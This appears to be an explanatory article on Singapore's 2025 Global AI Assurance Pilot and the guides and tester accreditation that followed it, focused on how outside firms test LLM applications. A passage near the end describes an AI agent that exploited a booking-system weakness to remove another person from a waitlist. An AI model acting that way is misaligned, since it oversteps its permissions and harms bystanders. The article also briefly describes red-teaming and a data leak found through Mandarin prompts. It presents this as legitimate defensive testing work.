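# Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot and the norms of third-party AI testing

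## What the pilot was and why Singapore ran it

From February to May 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired organisations that use generative AI with outside firms that test it. Seventeen organisations each put forward one application, such as an airport's chatbot or a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, and 16 specialist testing firms took part. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and develops Singapore's infocomm and media sector, organised the pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary for AI testing. They wanted to learn from practice what good independent testing of such applications looks like, and to write down the lessons for others.

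AI assurance means producing evidence, through testing or review, that an AI system does what it should, so that others can rely on it. In third-party testing, an organisation that neither built nor deployed the system produces this evidence.

### Models and applications

A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model (LLM), on which developers build many products. An application is the whole product around the model: the instructions the model receives, the documents it draws on, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the other software it connects to. Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, called the application a "skin" over the model in her *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week* (2025).

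A lot can go wrong in the application built around a model. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that the airline gives refunds for 90 days after purchase, when its policy allows 30. The underlying model may have passed every safety test its developer ran, because the answer isn't toxic or dangerous and the developer never saw the airline's policy. The application may have fetched an outdated page, or it may have fetched nothing and the model made up an answer. Either way, someone can find the error only by comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's rules.

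Teo described a high-tech manufacturer in the pilot whose chatbot helped staff answer customers' questions about product specifications. The manufacturer feared the chatbot would reveal confidential information, and Vulcan, the outside tester, found that it disclosed sales commission rates when prompted in Mandarin. A customer who knows the commission can estimate how much further the price can fall. Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the commission rates were the manufacturer's own information.

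In its main report on the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why an application is harder to vouch for than its model. The first is that the seriousness of an error depends on context. A hospital can tolerate far less made-up information from its software than an internal employee helpdesk can, and industry rules and local culture also change what counts as a failure. The second is that an application is more complex, because it connects the model to existing data, processes and systems, and each connection can fail. The Foundation concludes that work on model safety is "necessary, but not sufficient" for use in hospitals, banks and public services.

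The argument is sound but incomplete, because context also helps the tester. An airline chatbot has a narrow job and a written policy to check it against, while a general-purpose model has neither. The pilot's premise requires only that a good result on the model does not guarantee a good result on the product.

### From voluntary principles to outside testing

The pilot followed six years of voluntary guidance in Singapore. The country issued its Model AI Governance Framework at Davos on 23 January 2019 and revised it on 21 January 2020. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), a role that IMDA fills by law, published the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). The framework has two guiding principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. Its practical advice covers internal governance,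 how much humans should be involved in decisions, how to manage data and models, and how to communicate with the people affected. It has little on outside scrutiny, and the Commission reserved audits of algorithms for cases where a regulator asks for one as part of a forensic investigation.

AI Verify followed on 25 May 2022. IMDA and the Commission built it as a testing framework with a software toolkit, so that companies could check their systems against principles and show others the outcome. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 11 of these:

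- transparency
- explainability
- reproducibility
- safety
- security
- robustness
- fairness
- data governance
- accountability
- human agency and oversight
- inclusive growth, with societal and environmental well-being

Under each principle, a company works through a list of process checks and supplies evidence, often a document. For transparency, this includes its written policy on what it tells consumers. The toolkit adds technical tests, but the company runs these itself. According to the launch release, MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), AI Verify checks a developer's own claims. It does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias.

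Teo launched the AI Verify Foundation on 7 June 2023 to develop testing tools with the open-source community. IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) lists seven premier members that would guide it: IMDA, Aicadium, IBM, Microsoft, Google, Red Hat and Salesforce. Clyde & Co's *Singapore* (2023) reports that IMDA and the Foundation opened the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox on 31 October, together with a catalogue of baseline methods for evaluating LLMs. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and AI Verify Foundation announce first of its kind Generative AI*, each sandbox case was to include, where possible, a model developer, an application deployer and a third-party tester. The pilot would later involve deployers and testers but not model developers.

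On 30 May 2024 Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat launched a second governance framework, this one for generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions:

1. Accountability: who in the chain of developers, deployers and cloud providers answers to the user.
2. Data: its quality, and how to treat personal and copyright material in training.
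3. Trusted development and deployment: baseline safety practices, and disclosure of them in the manner of a food label.
4. Incident reporting.
5. Testing and assurance.
6. Security: new kinds of attack on the models themselves.
7. Content provenance: ways to tell where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it.
8. Safety and alignment research and development.
9. AI for public good: access, public services, workers' skills and sustainability.

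The pilot shows what the fifth, testing and assurance, involves in practice. The framework's one-page chapter on the subject covers how to test and who should test. The AI Verify Foundation expected outside testers to begin with the same benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts with fixed scoring) that developers use, and to move later to common methods that standards bodies could codify. It also wanted a pool of qualified, independent testers and eventually a scheme to accredit them. Less than a year later, the pilot put 16 firms to work and recorded their methods. Contrary to the foundation's expectation, the firms rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test content safety.

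### Why a government without hard rules wants testers

A company can fully follow voluntary guidance and still have no convincing way to show a customer that it did. Teo described the problem from the customer's side in Paris, in *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit* (2025). Banks increasingly use AI in approving credit, and she asked how an applicant can know that the system is not biased against them. Her answer was robust testing for fairness. She added that firms able to do this testing already existed but needed to find demand, and that the pilot would connect them with it.

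In her July 2025 address, Teo said more bluntly that people would not use household appliances or vehicles that nobody had properly tested, yet they encounter untested AI applications every day. She called this "a serious gap". Singapore did not simply write a standard and enforce it, she explained, because experts have to agree on standards first, and that takes time. In the meantime, she hoped that industry would start "soft" standards that could develop into formal ones. Denise Wong, a deputy commissioner at the data protection regulator, said in her *Keynote Address by Deputy Commissioner, Denise Wong, at IAPP Asia 2025* that regulators help companies by setting clear expectations of what "good" looks like. A regulator has to learn what "good" looks like for AI applications before it can set those expectations.

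Singapore also had an economic motive. In the *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI* (2025), Teo said that Singapore does not want to restrict the technology too much, but that harm would make people wary and the lost momentum would be hard to recover. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Andrews in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that a small and highly connected country cannot insulate itself from AI developments elsewhere. If it regulates too quickly, companies can take advantage of different rules in other countries. Offering itself as a place to test gives Singapore some relevance that its market alone would not.

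In her *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts* (2026), a year after the pilot's launch, Teo explained why outsiders should do the testing. A company can claim that its system is safe, she said, but it is another thing "to have someone attest to the safety of it". Outside testers bring independence, add to what a company can do in-house and find its blind spots. She also expected companies that could give high assurance on safety to stand out from their competitors and win business.

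A voluntary scheme depends heavily on that last claim, which is a forecast. If customers reward tested products, deployers will pay for tests and the market will grow without a law. If they don't, only the careful companies will come forward, and the gap Teo described will stay open for the rest. The government does not seem to rely on demand alone. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo said Singapore does not assume markets can solve every problem, and she announced a scheme to accredit testers because deployers ask whom they can trust.

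### How Singapore set the pilot up

Teo announced the pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris, and the official launch release is dated 11 February 2025. IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) presents it alongside two projects that tested models: a joint exercise with Japan and other countries on LLM safeguards in ten languages, and a red-teaming challenge (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) on four LLMs. The pilot, by contrast, dealt with finished products. The AI Verify Foundation's one-page primer for prospective participants, *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), specifies generative AI applications, "not models".

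The organisers had three goals. The first was to develop testing norms and practices that could feed into future standards. The second was to lay the foundations of a viable assurance market by raising awareness of what external assurance can do and creating a basis for accrediting testers later. The third was to inform plans for testing software, including the Foundation's own open-source toolkit, Moonshot.

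In its report the AI Verify Foundation announces three ground rules and then lists five:

1. The application must use at least one LLM or multimodal model (one that handles images, audio or video as well as text).
2. It must be live, or about to go live. Proofs of concept did not qualify.
3. The exercise must consist of technical testing, as opposed to checks on process compliance.
4. The tester must test the application, and not just the model underneath.
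5. The tester must be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The third and fifth rules differ from AI Verify, under which a company assessed itself and much of the evidence was paperwork. The second rule also made the exercise more realistic, because a live product comes with confidential data, busy staff and awkward software that a demonstration can leave out.

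IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for access to the test results. They studied how each deployer saw its risks, how the tester designed and ran the tests, and what both learned. Not having to share results with them presumably made it easier for a bank or a hospital to take part. It also means that readers can learn from the pilot how to test applications, but little about how reliable the 17 applications were.

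Organisations signed up for the pilot in February. Testing took place in March and April, and the lessons were drawn together in May, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* summary page. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How presented the findings at the Asia Tech x Singapore conference on 29 May 2025, according to IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025). The Foundation published its main report the same day, with a case study on each application.

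### Who took part

About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. The others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some deployers and testers found each other, and the Foundation matched the rest. The AI Verify Foundation lists these pairings:

| Deployer | Application | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmate | Scam and fact checker | Advai |
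| Fourtitude | Customer service chatbot for public-sector and utility clients | AIDX |
| Synapxe | HealthHub conversational assistant | AIDX |
| ultra mAInds | Enterprise search platform | AIDX, Aiquris |
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly |
| Changi Airport | AskMax concierge chatbot | Guardrails AI, PRISM Eval |
| HTX | Productivity co-pilot | Knovel |
| European financial institution | Investment insights for relationship managers | LatticeFlow |
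| NCS | Coding assistant | Parasoft |
| Standard Chartered | Client email generator for wealth managers | PwC |
| Multinational bank | Internal question-and-answer chatbot | PwC |
| Unique | Investment research assistant | QuantPi |
| MSD | Confidential | Resaro |
| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Resaro |
| Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports | SoftServe |
| European insurer | Road safety chatbot | Verify AI |
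| High-tech manufacturer | Multilingual internal knowledge bot | Vulcan |

The sixteenth testing firm, Ragas, gave expert advice without a partner of its own. The word "deployer" fits five of the organisations only loosely, because Fourtitude, MIND Interview, Tookitaki, Unique and ultra mAInds intended their applications for use at client companies.

Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served people inside an organisation, mostly specialists, and five served customers or the public. Twelve had a human in the loop, meaning a person in the workflow who could catch a mistake before it did harm. The pilot therefore provides more evidence about staff tools with human oversight than about public-facing products that run without it.

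The same goes for agents, systems in which a model directs a series of steps by itself. Fifteen of the applications used an LLM to summarise text and 13 to answer from documents that the application retrieved, but only three used one to run an agentic workflow. That was normal for early 2025. A year later, when agents had taken off, Teo recalled that they had "barely crept into the conversation" at the Paris summit.

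## How an outside firm tests an AI application

In its main report on the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation sets out four choices that a firm must make before it tests someone else's AI application: which risks to test, which metrics to use, what data to feed the application, and how to evaluate the output. In many of the 17 cases, the deployer and tester together worked 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. They spent so much of this time deciding what to test and how to test it that little remained for the tests themselves.

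Two firms tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot, in different ways. AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It filters each question, looks up information in the airport's documents, has an LLM write a reply, and checks the reply before sending it. PRISM Eval, from Paris, tried to make the chatbot misbehave, while Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated ordinary customers.

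### Choosing the risks

Each deployer listed the risks that mattered most to it, and the testers took on some of them. The AI Verify Foundation gives these counts:

| Risk | Applications tested for it |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable output | 15 |
| Breach of regulations or internal rules | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Weak security | 3 |
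| Inappropriate disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little transparency for users | 1 |

Accuracy came first because most of the applications worked from documents.

Some pairs, such as PwC and Standard Chartered, started from a comprehensive list of generative AI risks and rated how much each mattered to the application. Others, including the airport and its testers, started from what the deployer and its users cared about and left the regulatory frameworks for later. The Foundation found that the second approach is often faster, but the deployer may have to justify its choice of risks afterwards. A bank that expects questions from its regulator is probably better off starting from the full list.

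The airport cared about user safety, public trust and its reputation. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), PRISM Eval's tool can test for 17 categories of harmful behaviour, and the pair picked six, including disinformation, hate and illegal activities. Guardrails AI tested for made-up answers, toxic speech and over-refusal, which means declining a question that the chatbot has the information to answer. Testing for over-refusal matters because a chatbot that refused every question would do very well on the other tests.

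### Choosing the metrics

A metric turns a risk into a number. For over-refusal, the metric was the percentage of refused questions that AskMax should have answered. For Standard Chartered's email generator, PwC measured how often drafts contained invented or contradictory statements and how similar the drafts were when the inputs stayed the same.

Two testers can use the same name for different metrics. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source documents support an answer or only that they don't contradict it. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a refund within five days, but the airline's policy gives no time limit. The answer fails under the strict definition and passes under the loose one. A reader of a test report needs to know which definition the tester used.

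The tester also needs a threshold. PRISM Eval scored each of AskMax's replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and counted 3 or more as a successful attack. It reported the average number of steps an attack needed. The industry has no accepted standard for how many steps an attack should need before a public chatbot counts as robust enough, so the airport judged the result by its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with plain LLMs, but the comparison is only a rough guide because those models lack AskMax's filters and documents.

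Singapore's AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced AI, recommends in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) listing the failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, then fixing and retesting the application until none remain. For everything else, the tester can compare the application with its earlier versions, with human performance or with similar products.

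### A bias test with a borrowed threshold

MIND Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, had a threshold it could borrow. Its application scores job candidates' answers to three interview questions, and hiring managers see the scores. The tester, Fairly AI, checked it for bias with the impact ratio, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines for tools that score candidates as follows:

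impact ratio = scoring rate of a group ÷ scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 45% of women and 55% of men score above the median, the ratio for women is 45/55, or 82%. If the shares are 40% and 60%, it drops to 67%.

New York requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no pass mark. Fairly AI used a threshold of 80%, from the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, agencies generally treat a lower ratio of selection rates as evidence of adverse impact. The rule may not last, because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind the guidelines on selection procedures that contain it, according to the National Law Review.

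The AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025) describes how Fairly AI tested the application with artificial candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers. Fairly AI then calculated the ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. Because the answers were the same, any consistent gap in scores had to come from the demographic details. But this design can't detect bias that enters through the answers, for instance if the application gives lower scores to phrasing that is more common in one group. The pilot also left out the step that turns video and audio into text, where a strong accent could lower a candidate's score.

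The scores also varied from run to run, so Fairly AI repeated the test and used statistics to work out the minimum number of runs. Repeating the test matters because an unbiased application can look biased by chance. If its scores vary at random and it scores 50 candidates from each of two groups once, one group's ratio will fall below 80% about a third of the time. With 500 candidates in each group, this almost never happens.

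### Finding the test data

Testers in the pilot used four kinds of test data, and many combined several of them:

| Test data | Applications | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: invented but plausible cases, including rare ones | 10 | Covers situations that existing records miss | Takes imagination as well as automation |
| Use-case data: a fixed set made for this application | 9 | Close to the real job, and familiar to business teams | Historical records are often scarce |
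| Red-teaming | 7 | Adapts to the application's replies | Says little about ordinary use |
| Benchmarks | 5 | Ready to use and easy to repeat | Ignore the deployer's own facts and rules |

The AI Verify Foundation says in its summary that use-case data was the most common choice, but its chart shows simulation used in one more case. Benchmarks were the least common. They suited general risks, but none contains the right answers to questions about one company's internal documents. AIDX, which tested the HealthHub assistant, found fixed or universal test sets inadequate for real applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025).

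Finding or generating suitable data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. Confidentiality rules prevented the use of some real records, and old records often needed new labels from experts. Testers therefore made much of the data themselves. Verify AI had an LLM write questions from the document behind an insurer's road safety chatbot. Resaro took 100 typical queries from Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic into them.

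At the airport, PRISM Eval's tool sent about 27,000 hostile prompts, refining them based on AskMax's replies. Guardrails AI used the airport's own documents to generate about 100 multi-turn conversations per topic. Both firms tested a copy of the chatbot to avoid disturbing travellers. PRISM Eval's part alone took the airport's team and the tester about 50 hours each, and the chatbot's developer needed about a week to connect the two systems.

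### Choosing an evaluator

A person or a program then has to decide whether each output is acceptable. Human experts are the most reliable evaluators, but they are slow and expensive. Fixed rules are cheap and consistent, but they only suit questions with a clear answer, such as whether a date is correct. Statistical measures compare the wording or meaning of two texts and can miss nuance. An LLM-as-judge, a language model that scores another system's output, can handle large amounts of free text but makes its own mistakes. Smaller specialised models cost less to run than an LLM, but each does a narrower job.

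The AI Verify Foundation gives slightly different counts in its table and its text:

| Evaluator | Count in the table | Count in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 14 | 13 |
| LLM-as-judge | 13 | 14 |
| Rules | 9 | 10 |
| Statistical measures | 5 | none given |
| Smaller models | 4 | 4 |

Most testers used both humans and LLMs. Guardrails AI built a separate automated judge for each of its three risks at the airport. To find made-up answers, the judge split each reply into individual claims and checked them against the airport's documents. If a page about a terminal is out of date, a reply that repeats it will pass this check. Guardrails AI used a public detection model for toxic speech and a classifier, a model that sorts replies into categories, for over-refusal.

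### A full case: colonoscopy summaries at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on the tissue examined. It summarises the key facts and recommends when the patient should return, following the guidelines of the US Multi-Society Task Force. The hospital hoped to use it widely without someone checking every summary. It already used a popular open-source tool to score the summaries' quality automatically, but did not know whether to trust the scores.

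A general quality score can give every fact the same weight, so a summary with the wrong number of polyps might still score well, even though that error could make it useless to a doctor. The tester, SoftServe, therefore evaluated the facts and the recommendation separately, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* explains.

The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports with ground truth, meaning the answers that human experts had marked as correct. It also changed the application's instructions slightly, so that the output listed eight key facts in a fixed format that a program could read. These included the number of polyps, their size and the type of tissue. SoftServe then wrote the guideline's rules as Python code, which takes a set of facts and returns the recommendation that follows from them. With these pieces it designed five tests:

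- **Test A, facts:** Do the application's eight facts match the experts' facts?
- **Test B, recommendation:** Does the application's recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
- **Test C, consistency of the facts:** Do the application's facts fit together? If it reports no adenomas (a kind of polyp that can become cancerous), it should not give a size for the largest one.
- **Test D, consistency of the recommendation:** Does the application's recommendation follow from its own facts under the coded guideline?
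- **Test E, consistency of the ground truth:** Are the experts' records themselves consistent?

SoftServe did not run test E during the pilot. This leaves a gap, because an error in the ground truth makes a correct output look wrong. An LLM also helped extract facts for the evaluation, so the ground truth was no longer purely human work when the code compared it.

The whole exercise took the two teams about 30 hours. The scores are confidential, but SoftServe reported that extracting one fact at a time appeared to be much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. The hospital can use this finding to improve the application. The tester's code lacked rules for a few unusual cases, so it may have caused some of the mismatches.

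SoftServe also found reports where the recommendation was right although a fact was wrong. This can happen because several findings can lead to the same recommendation. Suppose a simplified guideline calls for an early return if a polyp is large or if its tissue looks worrying. If a patient's polyp is both, and the application gets the tissue type wrong but the size right, it still recommends an early return. For a patient whose polyp is small but worrying, the same mistake would produce the wrong advice. Another possible cause, which SoftServe suspected but did not investigate, is that the hospital had fitted its instructions too closely to familiar examples.

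A tester who looked only at the final recommendation would have counted that first patient as a success. Checking the intermediate steps exposes the mistake before it harms anyone and shows what to fix. If the recommendation follows from wrong facts, the hospital has to improve the extraction. The fault lies in how the application applies the guideline when the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong. The checks needed only Python scripts, with no LLM judge to score the summary.

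Testing the intermediate steps takes more work, and the deployer has to give the tester access to them. Testers had trouble getting this access in four of the pilot's cases. The AI Verify Foundation considers it necessary for agents, where an early mistake can pass through many later steps. Access also helps an attacker. Advai, which red-teamed Checkmate's scam checker, used its knowledge of how the agent passed work between steps to improve its attacks.

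### What a few hundred cases can show

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases. What such a number can show follows from a short formula. If an application fails on a share *p* of cases, and the tester draws *n* cases independently and at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a tester runs 100 cases and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were 3%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, and no more than that. The limit falls only as fast as the number of cases grows:

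| Random cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For a hospital that wants to stop checking every summary, 3% could mean 30 wrong summaries in every 1,000. The case study on the hospital mentions that validating accuracy in real use might take 1,000 examples, and the table supports a number of about that size.

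Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts per risk category, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, gives in an essay in the AI Verify Foundation's report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 92,000 figure comes from solving 0.9999ⁿ = 0.0001 for *n*, the number of prompts.

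The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's conclusion that testers can't find rare failures by brute force and should simulate the situations where failures are likely. But a tester who does this no longer has a random sample, so the result can't be read as a failure rate in ordinary use. PRISM Eval's 27,000 prompts test how well AskMax resists an attacker, so the airport can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary traveller will get a bad answer. Near-identical prompts cause a similar problem, because 100 versions of one question reveal much less than 100 different questions.

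### When a language model does the scoring

Larger samples need automated evaluators, and for free text the evaluator is usually an LLM acting as a judge. Leigh Bates of PwC, in another essay in the AI Verify Foundation's report, warns that the scores depend heavily on how the tester words the judge's instructions, and that it is hard to see why the judge gave a particular score. Bates also warns that the judge may be biased in the application's favour if both use the same model or related ones, although Bates had not observed this in PwC's own tests. Singapore AISI adds that an LLM judge can score the same output differently from one run to the next.

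Testers limit these risks by calibrating the judge against human scores. Experts score a sample of outputs, and the tester compares their scores with the judge's, rewrites the judge's instructions where the two disagree, and repeats the process. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds at the airport. Its staff then reviewed a sample of the results, balanced across topics, to check that the judges were still accurate. Shahul E.S. of Ragas advises experts to write down their reasons as well as their scores, because the tester can't work out from a bare "fail" what to change.

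The number of answers that experts review also matters. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a fairly good judge might catch 18 of them and also flag 5% of the correct answers, another 49. The measured failure rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Experts can easily correct this by reading the 67 flagged answers. The two errors that the judge missed are much harder to find because they are among the 933 answers that passed. If the experts read 100 of those at random, they have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one error.

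Testers can better measure what an LLM judge misses by giving it answers that experts already know to be wrong and counting how many it catches. Singapore AISI recommends stress-testing LLM judges in general, and advises against using them by default where rules or human reviewers would work better.

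## How the pilot's lessons became guidance, accreditation and a draft standard

Participants in the pilot asked for shared testing practice, standards, accreditation of testers and more automation. Martin Saerbeck of Aiquris found it easy to run tests and compute numbers, but hard to know which tests to run and how to read the results. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro wanted guidelines on building applications that are easy to test, and thought accrediting testers and their methods could make testing more consistent. The AI Verify Foundation quotes both on the website of the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, the pilot's ongoing successor. By October 2026 Singapore had opened the Sandbox, published two testing guides, accredited five firms and proposed an international standard.

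### The Sandbox

The Sandbox opened on 7 July 2025 and accepts applications at any time. Its entry rules are mostly the pilot's, but IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) adds that each test must teach the two bodies something new. Their examples in July 2025 were AI agents, inappropriate disclosure of data, industries that the pilot had missed, and tests with more automation or on a larger scale. A company whose chatbot closely resembles an earlier case may therefore not qualify, which makes the Sandbox more of a research programme than a testing service.

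The Foundation introduces deployers and testers, who choose their partners through commercial discussions. Each pair has up to three months to run the tests and write a case study, which the Foundation publishes. The case study describes the application's design, the risks, the metrics, the thresholds, the difficulties and the effort, but leaves out the test results. Participants don't have to follow IMDA's testing guide or use its software, but if they skip part of the guide, IMDA asks why so that it can improve the next version.

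IMDA and the Foundation charge nothing for their help. The tester may charge the deployer, particularly if it has already done a free test in the pilot or the Sandbox. In 2025 the organisers were working on partial funding for deployers, with preference for tests done in Singapore.

By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). This total appears to include the pilot's 17 applications. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts from February 2025, and the 17 plus the 13 in the latest group make 30. If so, the Sandbox added 13 applications in ten months, fewer than the pilot had tested in four. The novelty rule and the testers' fees may explain part of the slowdown, but demand does not appear to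 have surged.

Some of the new applications carry higher stakes than most of those in the pilot. AIDX tested MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support. Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses. Knovel tested an accounting product that uses autonomous agents. The hospital, Fourtitude and NCS had all taken part in the pilot, and each came back with a different tester, which is a small sign that they found outside testing worth the staff time.

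### A guide to testing applications

IMDA announced the Starter Kit, its voluntary guide to testing LLM applications, alongside the pilot's findings in May 2025. The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. More than 60 companies commented on it. In January 2026, IMDA published version 1.0, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which added a fifth risk, bias in decision making.

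The guide has three steps. The deployer or tester first identifies the relevant risks, decides how much to test and sets thresholds. The tester then tests the application's output, followed by its components. Finally, the team analyses the failures and decides whether to launch the application or to fix and retest it.

| Risk | Output testing | Component testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Is the application right about its own subject, and does it decline other subjects? | Document retrieval |
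| Bias in decision making | Do results differ between groups, or when only one attribute changes? | Model, instructions, input filters |
| Undesirable content | What harmful content appears, how easily, and does the application refuse too much? | Filters, instructions |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data comes out, how easily, and does the application refuse too much? | Filters, instructions |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Does it resist attacks from users, and attacks hidden in material that it reads? | Filters, instructions |

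In output testing, the tester sees only what a user would see. Component testing examines the application's parts, which the tester can try alone or switch off to see how the whole application changes. IMDA recommends component testing even when the output looks good, because an application can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents. SoftServe had found a similar problem at Changi General Hospital.

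IMDA repeats the pilot report's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for detecting very rare failures, but in practice it recommends far fewer, at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are a starting point, because even if 50 random prompts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be almost 6%.

Automation has come furthest for general risks. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how a company can connect its application to the Foundation's Moonshot toolkit and run tests from the guide. But when version 1.0 of the guide appeared, IMDA was still developing its own benchmarks for facts and undesirable content in Singapore and Southeast Asia, and for Singapore law. The guide recommends no public benchmarks for bias and data leakage, because those tests depend on the deployer's own decisions and data.

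### Why the guide has no universal pass mark

IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds, because how serious an error is depends on the context. For high-risk applications, it advises covering more topics and kinds of user, repeating the tests, and looking at the worst scores as well as the average. A team with little money can test a subset first and invest more if the results are poor.

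The guide sets a firm limit of zero failures on benchmarks that test for content linked to terrorism, child sexual exploitation or self-harm. An application that meets this limit may still produce such content in situations the benchmark doesn't cover. Where the law sets a minimum, that minimum applies. For everything else, the guide suggests the same comparisons as Singapore's AI safety institute, plus a comparison with the underlying model.

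Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of the answers to be safe. An application could therefore give 80 unsafe answers to the full set and still meet the threshold. But a single failure of the most serious kind, such as advice that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

IMDA wants teams to set thresholds before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. It still allows teams to raise or lower a threshold afterwards if they have evidence and document the reason. This is sensible, because 99% accuracy can be unacceptable if the remaining 1% is dangerous, while a later safeguard can make some errors tolerable. Because thresholds can change, an outsider learns very little from "passed" without knowing the threshold and its history.

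### A guide to testing agents

On 14 October 2026 IMDA released a second guide, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. Agents can use tools, read sensitive data and change things outside the conversation, so a tester has to examine an agent's actions as well as its output. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the guide has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the logs, and keep monitoring and retesting.

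IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have counted this as a success. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), the new guide has testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked.

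IMDA drew on the Sandbox and Singapore's AI safety institute, and consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The pilot alone would have provided little basis for the guide, since only three of its applications used agents.

### Accreditation for testers

A guide helps a deployer who already has a competent tester. Finding one is difficult because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, as the Foundation pointed out in EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The Foundation announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026 and launched it on 14 October. The first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

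The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, lists five areas of assessment:

- **Technical competence:** whether the firm can provide the testing services it claims, judged against guidance such as the Starter Kit.
- **Good standing:** a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- **Finances:** whether the firm is financially sustainable.
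- **Operations:** whether it is ready for the work and has the capacity.
- **Business scope:** whether its declared business matches what it can do.

The commitment to do business in Singapore serves the country's aim of building an assurance industry but has no obvious bearing on the quality of a test. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, and firms must then apply to renew it.

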